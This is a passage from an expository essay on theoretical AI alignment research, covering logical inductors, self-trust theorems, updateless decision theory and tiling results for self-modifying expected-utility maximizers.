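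A *trader* is a strategy for betting against these prices. It determines how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including today's. It must be efficiently computable, meaning that a program can write down its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Its orders must also depend continuously on the prices, so that a tiny change in a price changes them only slightly.

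Most sentences are still undecided on any given day, so the value of a trader's shares depends on which of them turn out to be true. A *plausible world* on day n is any assignment of true and false to sentences that agrees with the theorems revealed so far and with the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". Let W(φ) be 1 if φ is true in the world W, and 0 if it is false. If the trader buys sᵢ(φ) shares of φ on day i (a negative number if it sells), its gain in W by day n is the sum, over all sentences and all days up to n, of

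sᵢ(φ) × (W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)).

A trader *exploits* the market if, across all days and all plausible worlds, its losses are bounded but its gains are not. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, and a trader bought one share a day. Until the deductive process outputs this theorem, the shares are worthless in some plausible worlds. After that, every share is worth $1 in all of them, and the trader's total profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

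A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose T proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, and shares in φ and ψ cost 20 and 30 cents. A trader can buy one of each for 50 cents, and once the deductive process has revealed "φ or ψ", the pair is worth at least $1 in every plausible world. The criterion therefore also constrains the prices of sentences that T never decides.

The criterion weakens an older test of rationality. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a reasoner's probabilities should never let a bookmaker devise bets that guarantee the reasoner a loss. But a bookmaker who knows a logical fact the reasoner has not yet worked out can devise such bets, so only a reasoner that knows every logical fact passes the test. Garrabrant and colleagues instead limit the bookmaker's computing time and allow the reasoner to lose a finite amount while it learns.

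### How the program sets its prices

The program defends itself against every trader at once.

1. It lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere on this list. On day n, only the first n traders take part.
2. It makes a version of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. The version with budget b scales down its orders so that it cannot lose more than $b in any plausible world.
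3. It combines all these versions into one large trader, giving the kth trader with budget b a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. With these weights, all the versions together can lose at most $2. If any one of them exploits the market, the large trader therefore does too.
4. It finds prices at which the large trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever sentences are true. Over all days this adds up to no more than $1, so the large trader does not exploit the market, and neither does any trader on the list.

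For step 4, suppose we raise the price of each sentence the large trader wants to buy and lower the price of each one it wants to sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot gain anything. The program then searches for fractions close enough to these prices.

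### Believing theorems before proving them

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the results, explains informally why such prices are reasonable. If the prices didn't reflect a pattern that a polynomial-time program could identify, a clever trader could use the pattern to make money.

The simplest example is *provability induction*. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ... be theorems of T that a program can write down quickly, however long their proofs are. Then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 as n grows. If the price of φₙ kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof to appear, collect at least 10 cents and start again. Its gains would grow without limit, though it would never risk more than $1.

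Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician Hardy learning to trust Ramanujan. After verifying enough of Ramanujan's unproved formulas, Hardy starts to trust new ones that he is far from being able to prove. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but T can prove this only for one input at a time, by running the program. By day n the inductor similarly learns to expect one of these three outputs for input n, even if the run will take many more days to finish.

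The same theorem leads the inductor to believe T's finite consistency statements, Con(n). If T is consistent, then for any computable function f,

Pₙ(Con(f(n))) approaches 1.

T can prove each of these statements, and they are quick to write down because they can describe f without stating its value, so provability induction applies.

The inductor has to write far less than an agent that relies on certificates. If f(n) = 2ⁿ, the statement on day 100 covers proofs of up to about 10³⁰ symbols. If the constant in Pudlák's lower bound is 1, a certificate for that length has more than 10²⁶ symbols. The inductor can believe the statement without writing any proof of it, even when f grows much faster than 2ⁿ.

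An inductor whose deductive process uses only Peano arithmetic also learns to believe the finite consistency statements of ZFC, if ZFC is consistent. Pudlák's conjecture implies that Peano arithmetic has no polynomial-length proofs of those statements.

A logical inductor also learns to doubt the consistency of inconsistent theories. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of such theories, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to the nth theory being consistent approaches 0 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to have been found by then. A program that assumed every theory was consistent until somebody found a contradiction would also believe in the consistency of consistent theories, but it would still trust these inconsistent ones.

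A certificate settles its statement for good, but the inductor gives no such certainty, because the theorem allows its price for Con(f(n)) to be badly wrong on any particular day. The theorem also doesn't cover the general claim that Con(n) holds for every n. Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute its own consistency, and the inductor's probability for such a sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, and so on, halving the limit each time. It would spend at most $1 in total on an unlimited number of shares, all of which would pay out in some plausible world.

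No other program can fully avoid this limitation. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if a computable reasoner's beliefs are coherent in the limit, there are some general claims it cannot approach certainty about, even though it has seen that each instance is true.

The inductor likewise treats the bounded and unbounded forms of the soundness schema differently. T proves every sentence of the bounded form □ₖφ → φ, so the inductor learns to believe these sentences when a program can list them quickly. If T does not prove φ, then by Löb's theorem it does not prove the unbounded form □φ → φ either, and the inductor's probability for □φ → φ settles below 1.

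### A price for a sentence about its own price

A logical inductor is a program, so T can represent it and prove what its prices are. "P₁₀₀(φ) is above 0.7" is therefore an ordinary sentence of arithmetic, whereas Christiano's logic needed a special symbol for the agent's probabilities.

The *introspection theorem* concerns sentences φₙ that a program can write down quickly, bounds aₙ and bₙ, and margins δₙ that shrink to 0. There are then errors εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that for every n:

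- If aₙ + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ(aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ) > 1 − εₙ.
- If Pₙ(φₙ) is below aₙ − δₙ or above bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ(aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ) < εₙ.

The inductor eventually assigns probabilities near 1 to true statements about its current prices and near 0 to false ones, except when a price is very close to one of the bounds. This happens because traders have access to today's prices. They can determine immediately which of these statements are true, although the deductive process may take much longer to confirm it, and can profit from any that the inductor misprices.

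This allows a version of the liar paradox for each day. Let χₙ be a sentence for which T proves

χₙ ↔ Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.3.

Each χₙ is true if its own price on day n is below 30 cents.

- If the price is 20 cents, χₙ is true. A trader who buys a share gains 80 cents.
- If the price is 40 cents, χₙ is false. A trader who sells a share gains 40 cents.
- If the price keeps returning to values like these, traders can gain without limit, so Pₙ(χₙ) must approach 0.3.

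A trader that bought one share whenever the price was below 30 cents and sold one otherwise would still make money every day. It would gain more than 70 cents on each purchase and at least 30 cents on each sale. The continuity rule excludes this strategy because its orders jump from buying to selling at 30 cents. A permitted trader might buy one share at 29 cents, a tenth of a share at 29.9 cents and nothing at 30, so its profit shrinks as the price approaches 30 cents.

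Each χₙ is either true or false, and anyone who computes the price precisely enough can find out which. But no efficient trader can reliably tell in advance. As n grows, the proportion of true sentences among the first n keeps returning arbitrarily close to 30 per cent.

The inductor also avoids the problem with H, the sentence equivalent to "my probability is below 1", which made Christiano's agent certain of a number that is not ordinary. The inductor has a separate version of H for each day, and its price for the nth day's version approaches $1 as n grows. Each day's price is an ordinary rational number, and that day's version of H is true if the price is below $1 and false if it is exactly $1.

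### Deferring to later prices

Let m = f(n) be a day later than n, such as 2n or 2ⁿ, where f can be computed in time polynomial in f(n). For a quantity X between 0 and 1, the inductor's expectation Eₙ(X) is the average of its probabilities that X exceeds 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n.

Suppose a program can quickly write down definitions of quantities X₁, X₂, X₃, ... between 0 and 1. Then

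Eₙ(Xₙ) − Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ)) approaches 0.

For sentences, this implies that Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ(Pₘ(φₙ)) approaches 0, so the inductor's probability today is close to the probability it expects, on average, to assign on day m. Suppose φₙ states that some far-off digit of π is a 7, and the inductor will have calculated the digit by day m. It can give φₙ a probability of 10 per cent today while expecting a 10 per cent chance that this will rise to about 1 and a 90 per cent chance that it will fall to about 0. But it cannot go on pricing such sentences at 30 cents while expecting an average price of 50 cents later, because traders would buy now and sell then.

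Trust requires more than this. The inductor should also believe that if its later probability is high, φₙ is probably true. For a threshold pₙ and a margin δₙ above 0, let wₙ be 0 if the later price Pₘ(φₙ) is at most pₙ, and 1 if it is at least pₙ + δₙ, rising in a straight line in between. Let vₙ be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The *self-trust theorem* states that

Eₙ(vₙwₙ) ≥ pₙ × Eₙ(wₙ) − eₙ,

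where the error eₙ shrinks to 0. Roughly, given that its later probability for φₙ will be above pₙ, the inductor's probability for φₙ today is at least about pₙ. It might now think φₙ unlikely, but on the assumption that it will later be more than 95 per cent sure of φₙ, it gives φₙ at least about 95 per cent.

This reading depends on Eₙ(wₙ) not being too small. If the inductor assigns a very low probability to a high later price, the error eₙ can be larger than both other terms, and the theorem then guarantees nothing.

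A trader could make money from an inductor that repeatedly failed to defer in this way. Suppose the threshold is 90 cents. Let B be the sentence "the price of φₙ on day m will be above 90 cents", and let A be the sentence "B and φₙ are both true". Suppose that today B costs 50 cents and A costs 40 cents. If the inductor trusted its later price, A would cost at least 45 cents, which is 90 per cent of the price of B.

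1. Today the trader buys one share of A for 40 cents and sells 0.9 of a share of B for 45 cents. It has 5 cents left over.
2. If the price of φₙ on day m is 90 cents or less, A and B are both false. The trader owes nothing and keeps the 5 cents.
3. If the price is above 90 cents, B is true, and the trader owes 90 cents. It sells a share of φₙ for more than 90 cents, which covers the debt. A is now true exactly when φₙ is, so its share of A will pay whatever it owes on φₙ. It again keeps at least 5 cents.

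The trader can profit without determining whether φₙ is true. If the same mistake keeps recurring and the trader caps how much it has at stake at any time, its total gain grows without bound.

Step 3 breaks the continuity rule, because the trader sells a whole share just above 90 cents and none at 90 cents. The theorem therefore uses the gradual weight wₙ. Garrabrant and colleagues first show that the inequality holds for the prices on day m, when the price for φₙ is available to the inductor. They then use *preemptive learning*, the result that if a certain kind of price always reaches a given level eventually, the inductor learns to set it at that level by day n.

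The gradual weight also keeps the theorem from requiring too much trust. Suppose φₙ is equivalent to "the price of φₙ on day m will be below 50 cents". The inductor should conclude that φₙ is false if it learns that the later price will be exactly 50 cents, but it should give φₙ a probability of about one half if it learns only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents, and the theorem permits both answers.

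Unlike Christiano's agent, a logical inductor can defer to a better-informed version of itself. If f(n) = 2ⁿ, the later prices come after exponentially more days of computation, and the inductor need not predict them. In this respect it satisfies the Vingean principle. But the proofs of these theorems assume that T is consistent, so an agent that reasons in T cannot simply repeat them to prove that its later beliefs are trustworthy.

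### How long does the learning take?

All these guarantees apply only in the limit as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor remains one if its prices change on finitely many days, so its prices could be nonsense for the first billion days. The theorems alone therefore give no assurance to an agent deciding on a particular day whether to trust its future self. They also apply to infinite sequences of sentences, whereas an agent may face an important question only once.

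There is also no program that can calculate how long to wait for a theorem's price to get close to 1. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence φ and every ε > 0, a day after which the price of φ would stay above 1 − ε if φ were a theorem. One could then search for a proof of φ in T while checking, for smaller and smaller ε, whether the price stays above 1 − ε after the computed day. If T proves φ, the search finds a proof. If not, the price settles below 1, and the check eventually finds a price too low for a theorem. This procedure would determine for every sentence whether T proves it, which no program can do.

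That argument applies to every logical inductor over a theory this strong, so a better algorithm cannot provide a computable waiting time for all theorems. A logical inductor could still learn faster on narrower classes of sentences, and Garrabrant and colleagues left the trade-off between running time and learning speed as an open problem.

The known algorithm is also far too slow to run. It searches through possible lists of prices, and for each list it checks the large trader's gain under every combination of truth values. For only 100 sentences, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. The algorithm also cannot concentrate on the sentences that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They compare it to Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal of prediction whose basic idea of rewarding accurate experts is common in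 practical machine learning.

Restricting the traders to, say, linear time would reduce the computation the algorithm needs, but the inductor would then learn fewer patterns. The choice of polynomial time is largely a convenience. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows that keeping only the prices from certain widely spaced days of a polynomial-time inductor yields an inductor that even exponential-time traders cannot exploit. The guarantees per day are stronger, but each of those days takes much longer to reach.

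*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) gives an algorithm that needs much less computation and satisfies a related criterion. The criterion replaces traders with hypotheses that recommend decisions and promise rewards. The agent must keep testing these hypotheses and follow those whose recommendations yield the promised rewards. If the hypotheses need time g(t) at step t, the agent needs about g(t) × q(t), where q can grow as slowly as the designer likes. The algorithm achieves this by tracking only finitely many hypotheses at a time. But the criterion concerns the rewards of decisions, not the probabilities of sentences, so the self-trust theorem does not carry over automatically.

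Logical induction is still used as a theoretical model. In 2026 Levine presented it as one answer to how a bounded agent should assign probabilities to statements it has not yet proved or disproved. Levine's example is the sentence "my opponent will cooperate". FairBotₖ defects if the proof it needs is even one symbol over its length limit, whereas an agent using a logical inductor's probabilities could become more confident in the sentence as its search went on.

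### Does the trust extend to a successor?

The self-trust theorem applies to later prices set by the same program. The trader in the argument buys shares on day n and completes the deal in the same market on day m. If a parent builds a successor that runs a different program, the parent's traders cannot trade at the successor's prices, so the argument fails at step 3.

An easy exception is a faster program that produces exactly the same prices. If T can prove, day by day, that the prices match, the parent can learn that the two agree and trust the new program as it trusts itself. But a successor with a better method of reasoning would produce different prices, so this exception does not cover it. Even two logical inductors that use the same theory need not agree on sentences the theory leaves undecided, such as its own consistency, and the theorem gives neither a reason to defer to the other.

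A logical inductor only sets prices, but a successor also acts, so the parent might trust the successor's probabilities completely and still object to its goals.

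## When does an expected-utility maximizer see no gain in rewriting itself?

The parent agent in the 2013 model acts only after proving that its action will achieve the goal. An *expected-utility maximizer* doesn't need such a proof. It assigns each outcome a *utility*, a number for how much it values that outcome, and takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. It may build a successor that it thinks has a 2 per cent chance of failing, if every alternative looks worse.

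An expected-utility maximizer tiles if it never strictly prefers an action that rewrites it to the best action that leaves it unchanged. An agent that tiles may still rewrite itself when it expects to lose nothing by doing so. It compares actions using its present utilities, so it judges a rewrite that would give it new goals by how well the resulting behaviour would serve its old ones.

Demski and colleagues proved several theorems of this kind, which they call mathematical sketches. They say one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. The two agents may be the same machine at different times, or a person and an AI system. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a project description, Demski says he lost interest in approaching tiling through Löb's theorem because results about probabilistic agents seemed strong enough. He also treats tiling as a test of decision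 theories and thinks most existing ones fail it.

### Rewriting oneself before a coin lands

*Counterfactual mugging*, a thought experiment Vladimir Nesov published in 2009, shows how a decision theory can fail. A being called Omega, who can predict the agent perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100 if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The agent knows these rules and knows that Omega predicts perfectly.

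Suppose the coin lands heads. The agent now knows that it is not in the world where Omega hands out $100, so paying would be a pure loss, and it refuses. Before the flip, however, being disposed to pay had an expected value of ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45, and being disposed to refuse was worth nothing. If the agent could have rewritten itself then so that it would pay, it would have strictly preferred to do so.

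The agent changes its mind because it *updates*, meaning that after seeing heads, it recalculates expected utility as though tails had never been possible. Causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes, and evidential decision theory, which judges it by what it indicates, both recommend updating and refusing.

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes the reason to rewrite. A UDT agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance, judging by its *prior*, the probabilities it had before observing anything. It therefore pays when Omega asks for the money.

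A UDT agent can still learn from evidence. Demski and colleagues vary the game by using a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and showing the agent some practice flips. Suppose that, after tails, Omega considers only what the agent would have done after seeing those same flips. The agent should use the flips to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if that estimate is below 10/11. After ten heads in ten flips, the estimate is 11/12, so the agent refuses. If Omega instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of what the flips showed. The agent acts on the evidence in the first game because Omega's prediction depends on that evidence.

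### Choosing a whole policy at once

A *policy*, written π, assigns one action to every observation the agent might make, where an observation includes the agent's memories. The agent's own policy is π*, and E(u | π* = π) is its expected utility, under its prior, given that its policy is π. The agent can evaluate this for many policies because it does not yet know which one it will follow.

Dai's revised theory, UDT 1.1, selects the policy with the highest value:

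π* = argmax E(u | π* = π), over all policies π.

"Argmax" means the option that gives the largest value, whereas "max" means the value itself.

A *self-modifying action* forces the agent to respond in particular ways to other observations. For each such action, the model also includes an imitation that looks the same from outside but doesn't change the agent. For example, a robot that can alter its circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to. The *effective policy* of π describes how the agent would end up behaving. It replaces each self-modifying action in π with its imitation, and replaces π's responses with the ones that action would have forced. In the mugging, if the policy is "rewire myself to pay, and refuse if asked", its effective policy is "pretend to rewire myself, and pay if asked".

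This procedure has to finish and give a single answer, so the model excludes problems in which two actions keep overwriting each other.

The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs one assumption, *policy fairness*, which is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Under this assumption, an agent may lose utility for walking east, since it could have walked west, but not for being written in one programming language rather than another. Some such assumption is necessary, because agents could otherwise lose utility just for not rewriting themselves.

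Theorem 1 states that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. Any self-modifying policy leads to the same behaviour as its effective policy, which contains no self-modification, so by fairness the two are worth the same.

Demski and colleagues found this result unsatisfying. UDT 1.1 settles every response in a single calculation, so the agent has no later decisions to trust. A powerful agent also could not work this way. With 100 possible observations and two actions for each, it would have to compare 2¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10³⁰, so realistic agents have to do some new thinking when a situation arises.

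### Choosing one action at a time

Dai's original theory, UDT 1.0, makes a separate choice for each observation o:

π*(o) = argmax E(u | π*(o) = a), over the actions a available at o.

The agent still uses its prior, but it treats its responses to other observations as facts it may be uncertain about. This allows the agent to trust itself, but also to make a new kind of mistake.

Suppose an experimenter asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round and asks again. The agent receives $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for pressing one of each. It knows these rules in both rounds. If it assigns probability q to pressing green in the other round, pressing green has an expected payoff of 10q dollars and pressing red has one of 5(1 − q) dollars. It therefore presses red whenever q is below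 1/3. An agent that expects itself to press red does so both times and gets $5 instead of $10.

Dai noticed this flaw and introduced UDT 1.1 in 2010 to fix it. UDT 1.1 compares all four policies and picks green twice. UDT 1.0 would also pick green twice if the two rounds looked identical, because a single choice would then cover both.

If an agent stuck on pressing red can press green now and rewrite itself to press green next time, it can raise its winnings from $5 to $10. A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 must therefore exclude situations like this, in which the agent gains by rewriting itself.

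Theorem 2 does this with an assumption called *policy coordination*. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent must judge each action in that policy to be at least as good as the action it would take itself. The agent stuck on red violates this condition because it knows that pressing green twice is the better policy but considers a single green press worse than a single red one.

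If policy fairness and policy coordination hold, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did at some observation, so that its policy includes the self-modifying action there. Fairness implies that its effective policy is worth the same as its policy. Coordination then implies that the agent judges the effective policy's action at that observation to be at least as good as the self-modifying one. That action does not modify the agent, which contradicts the strict preference.

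The theorem assumes that the agent considers its own decisions good, which is why the agent trusts itself. Demski and colleagues called that assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and wanted a proof in which the agent reasons about how it makes decisions.

### The third theorem, step by step

Theorem 3 concerns a self-modifying action m, taken at one observation, o, that forces an action c at another observation, o′. The model has no explicit time, but it is easiest to think of o as now and o′ as later. Write V(a) for the agent's expected utility if it takes action a now, and V(a, b) if it takes a now and b later. Let m̂ be the imitation of m.

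Two descriptions of the later action matter:

- J is the later action in the best *pair* of actions, found by comparing V(a, b) for every b and every a that does not modify the agent.
- K is the later action that UDT 1.0 would select on its own, by comparing the expected utility of each b without fixing what the agent does now.

The agent can reason about J and K without having worked out which actions they are, just as a person can talk about the tallest building in a city without knowing which building it is.

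The theorem has five assumptions.

- *Limited self-modification.* Each self-modifying action forces exactly one response, at a different observation, and the forced response is not itself self-modifying. This prevents chains in which one rewrite triggers another.
- *Fine-grained fairness.* V(m) = V(m̂, c). Rewriting is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewrite and then taking the forced action anyway.
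- *Faith in joint argmax.* The largest V(a, J) is at least as large as the largest V(a, b). The agent values "J, whatever it is" as highly as it would if it had found the best pair.
- *Action coordination.* The agent is certain that J and K are the same action. When it chooses its later action separately, it will arrive at the one that belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of the decision procedure.* The agent is certain that its later action will be K. It knows the rule it will use, but need not know the result.

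In the argument below, a ranges over actions that do not modify the agent, and b over all later actions.

1. V(m) = V(m̂, c), by fine-grained fairness. Limited self-modification ensures that c is the only forced response.
2. V(m̂, c) ≤ the largest V(a, c), because m̂ is one of the actions a.
3. The largest V(a, c) ≤ the largest V(a, b), because c is one of the actions b.
4. The largest V(a, b) ≤ the largest V(a, J), by faith in joint argmax.
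5. The largest V(a, J) = the largest V(a, K), by action coordination.
6. The largest V(a, K) = the largest V(a), by knowledge of the decision procedure. The agent is already certain that it will do K, so assuming this changes nothing.

So V(m) is no larger than the largest V(a), and some action that leaves the agent unchanged is at least as good as m.

### The button game in numbers

Suppose the agent is in the first round and is certain that it will press green in the second. It could press green now and rewire itself to press red next time, but this rewrite is worth $0 because the presses do not match. In line 2, the agent keeps the forced red press but may change its current press, and two red presses are worth $5. In line 3, it may change both, and two green presses are worth $10. The agent knows that J and K are both green, so lines 4 to 6 keep the value at $10. Pressing green without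 rewiring is therefore worth $10 more than the rewrite.

A more tempting rewrite is to press green now and rewire to press green next time. By fairness it is worth $10 to any agent. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the agent expects of its second press:

| Expected second press | Press green | Press red | Press green and rewire to green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly green | $10 | $0 | $10 |
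| Certainly red | $0 | $5 | $10 |
| Green with probability 0.9 | $9 | $0.50 | $10 |

The agent that is certain of green gains nothing by rewiring. The two options tie, so it may rewire anyway, but it would not if rewiring cost even one cent.

The agent that is certain of red would gain $5 by rewiring itself. Its prior did not account for the chance to rewire, and it expects to press red in the second round because it will then assume it pressed red in the first. So K is red, but J is green. Action coordination fails, and the value drops from $10 to $5 in line 5.

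The agent that gives green a probability of 0.9 is certain that it will press whichever button belongs to the best pair, so it has no coordination problem. But it has not finished working out which button that is. Such doubt would be odd in a game this simple, though normal with thousands of possible actions. The doubt makes "press green now, and J later" worth only $9, so faith in joint argmax fails in line 4, and the agent would pay up to $1 to fix its second press in advance.

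The loss of $1 is no accident. A follow-up note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, repeats the proof with an allowance for error. If the agent undervalues "J, whatever it is" by at most ε, no rewrite can look better than leaving itself alone by more than ε. Lines 5 and 6 are exact equalities, so they pass the error on without enlarging it. (Attempts to make the error shrink as a limited agent learns are a separate subject.)

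### Does the theorem assume the trust it was meant to derive?

This argument doesn't use Löb's theorem, and, as Armstrong observed, the theorem's probabilistic counterpart is false. But the agent does need an assumption that plays the role of the soundness schema, namely that if its own calculation ranks an action highest, that action is worth as much as the best one.

No known theorem prevents a probabilistic agent from believing this about its calculations, but the proof gives it no reason to, because faith in joint argmax is one of the proof's assumptions. The agent with a 90 per cent expectation of green has made no logical mistake, and it still wants to rewrite itself.

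Demski and colleagues count their result as Vingean because the agent need not know which actions it will take, only that UDT 1.0 will select them. They acknowledge that faith in joint argmax is a strong assumption. An agent that satisfies it must either know exactly how good its later action will be or overestimate it, before knowing what the action is. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be without knowing the move, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

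The problem is worse if the agent's probabilities obey the ordinary rules. Action coordination and knowledge of the decision procedure make the agent certain that its later action will be J. V(a, J) is then the average of V(a, b) over the later actions b it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. Faith in joint argmax requires the largest such average to be as large as the largest V(a, b) for any pair. An average can equal the maximum only if every value with nonzero weight equals the maximum.

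So an agent of this kind may be unsure which of several equally good actions it will take, but it must be certain that it will take one of them. A chess player undecided between two winning moves could satisfy the condition, but not if she suspects, even slightly, that she will overlook both. Overestimation can't help the agent meet the condition, because an average is never above the maximum.

Such certainty also makes it difficult to compare actions. The agent needs a value for V(a, b) even when it is certain that it will not do b, and ordinary conditional probability leaves that value undefined. The rules of the button game specify this value, but most situations have no such rules.

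Theorem 3 therefore derives much less trust than it first seems to. It improves on Theorem 2, which simply assumed that the agent approves of its own decisions. Theorem 3 separates that approval into beliefs that can fail independently, as the button game shows, and it covers every permitted rewrite without requiring the agent to examine each one. But it does not explain why an agent that has not finished its calculations should put full value on their outcome. An agent with computational uncertainty need not obey all the rules of probability, so the argument about averages does not apply to it directly. If it does not obey them, it needs another reason to trust its later choices.

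A second weakness, according to Demski and colleagues, is that the proof relies heavily on the agent's beliefs about its own expectations. They suggest that Christiano's probabilistic logic could make such beliefs rigorous, but accept that the improved theorem would still be somewhat unrealistic, because no program could compute the probabilities. An agent that had these probabilities would also know which action it was going to take, unless two actions tied.

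An earlier version of the proof, in an appendix, requires a simpler kind of self-trust. The agent must expect its best later action to achieve the maximum when it already knows its current action. But the proof also requires that learning one action never changes which other action is best. The button game violates this condition whatever the agent believes, because the best reply to green is green and the best reply to red is red. Theorem 3 can apply to the game as long as the agent expects to coordinate on green.

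### What the model counts as a rewrite

A self-modifying action in these theorems always succeeds in overwriting specific responses with specific actions, but it cannot inspect the agent's existing policy and base the change on it. Fairness also removes a common reason for rewriting a program, which is to make it run faster. If a faster program would take the same actions, the model gives it the same value as the slow one, even though a real agent might save time or electricity. The theorems show that certain agents would not rewrite themselves to *act* differently, but they don't settle whether those agents would rewrite themselves to run more efficiently.

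Limited self-modification is the most severe restriction, because an agent with access to its own code could change thousands of responses by editing one line. Demski and colleagues expect that a better theorem could relax it considerably, but they doubt it can be removed entirely for agents that learn from experience. A permanent rewrite affects infinitely many later responses, and the agent will never have seen all the consequences.

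*Communication & Trust* (2025), a sequel, drops the requirement that rewrites always work. As Demski describes it in *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), the sequel has no special class of self-modifying actions. Instead, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. For example, a robot may unintentionally change its later behaviour by walking through a magnetic field or letting a stranger handle its circuits. Demski considers the sequel an incremental improvement.

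Demski's more recent work moves away from updateless decision theory. According to his mentor profile (*Abram Demski*) at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he has given lower priority to perfecting decision theory and now studies trust between learners that update. He models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and the progress of AI as another, and asks when the first should trust the second.

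## Does tiling survive when the agent cannot compute its own best action?

The third tiling theorem of Demski and colleagues relies on faith in joint argmax, which means the agent must fully value its best later action before finding that action. An agent that is still calculating has no obvious reason to do so. Logical inductors, however, learn to trust beliefs they have not yet computed, so several researchers have tried to build tiling agents from them or from related learners.

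### Trusting oneself over a simpler program

Sam Eisenstat proved an early result of this kind. Eisenstat's agent chooses between two actions, 0 and 1, each day. Its utility U lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the infinite sequence of actions. U is also computable and *continuous*, which means that a long enough opening stretch of actions fixes it to within any margin. On day t the agent consults a logical inductor's expectations, Eₜ, and takes action 0 if

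Eₜ(U(past, 0, self)) ≥ Eₜ(U(past, 1, self)).

Otherwise it takes action 1. Here "past" is the list of its actions so far, and "self" stands for all the actions it will go on to choose.

Because U is continuous, later actions affect it less and less. The difference in U between any two options would therefore shrink to zero, and comparing them in the limit would not show which is better. The proof rescales U each day so that these differences need not vanish.

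Let B be a program that quickly computes an action for each day. The theorem is that, for any fixed number of days c, the agent learns not to prefer letting B choose its next c actions. Any expected gain from letting B choose shrinks to zero or becomes negative as the day t increases.

The main assumption is that the agent's expected utility for "I take whatever action I take" approaches its expected utility for the specific action it does take. This must hold even if someone has tampered with the agent's last few actions. Each comparison in the argument below holds up to an error that vanishes as t grows.

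1. By the assumption, "my action, whatever it is" is worth as much as the specific action the agent will take.
2. That action is worth at least as much as B's action, because the agent picks whichever has the higher expected utility.
3. The agent can run B, so it values "B's action, whatever it is" the same as B's specific action. Letting B act for one day is therefore no improvement.
4. Now suppose that letting B act for k days is no improvement. The agent's expectation for this plan is close to the expectation it thinks it will have, on average, when the k days are over.
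5. At that point, by lines 1 to 3, it will see no gain in letting B act for one more day.
6. Since the agent trusts its later expectations, it also sees no gain today in letting B act for k + 1 days.

### What the proof cannot cover

Line 3 requires the agent to work out B's actions in advance. If B reacted to its surroundings, or used prices that the inductor has not yet set, the agent could not predict its actions in time. The result falls short of the Vingean principle because the agent compares itself only with programs it can predict. The agent also has to spell out its own later actions one by one, which is unlikely to work in a more general theorem.

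The number of days c must also stay fixed. The proof needs a separate near-equality for each of the 2ᶜ ways of tampering with the last c actions. If c grew with time, the proof might need new near-equalities faster than the agent could learn them. Suppose it needed one more each day, and the nth took 2ⁿ days to become accurate. On day 1,000, only nine of the thousand would be accurate. The agent would then believe that a plan would succeed if it kept following it, but reject the plan because it doubted that it would follow every step.

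Changing the other assumptions reveals further obstacles.

- *Predictors.* Because U depends only on the actions, the agent can work out afterwards what any other action would have earned. It therefore reasons like causal decision theory, and it handles badly any situation in which somebody predicts its choice.
- *Hostile environments.* An environment can simulate the agent and penalize exactly the action it takes. The agent then expects 0 from "whatever I do" but ½ from each specific action, so the main assumption fails. It also has a real incentive to become a different kind of agent.
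- *Rare sequences.* The agent could instead estimate its utility conditional on taking a particular sequence of actions. But any long sequence has a tiny probability, and dividing by that probability makes the estimate unstable.
- *Memory.* The inductor prices every kind of mathematical sentence, so its traders need the list of past actions to find the sentence about the agent's own situation. If the agent forgets old actions, its later self may evaluate a past in which B was never in charge.
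- *Untried actions.* The agent gets no feedback on actions it never takes, and rewriting its own code is often one of them.

### Handing over control one day at a time

In 2018 a researcher writing as Diffractor tried to avoid several of these obstacles in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*. Each day, the agent outputs an action and the program that will be in charge the next day. An expected-utility maximizer tiles if the program it chooses is also an expected-utility maximizer. The proof uses only one day of lookahead, which might keep errors from building up over a long chain.

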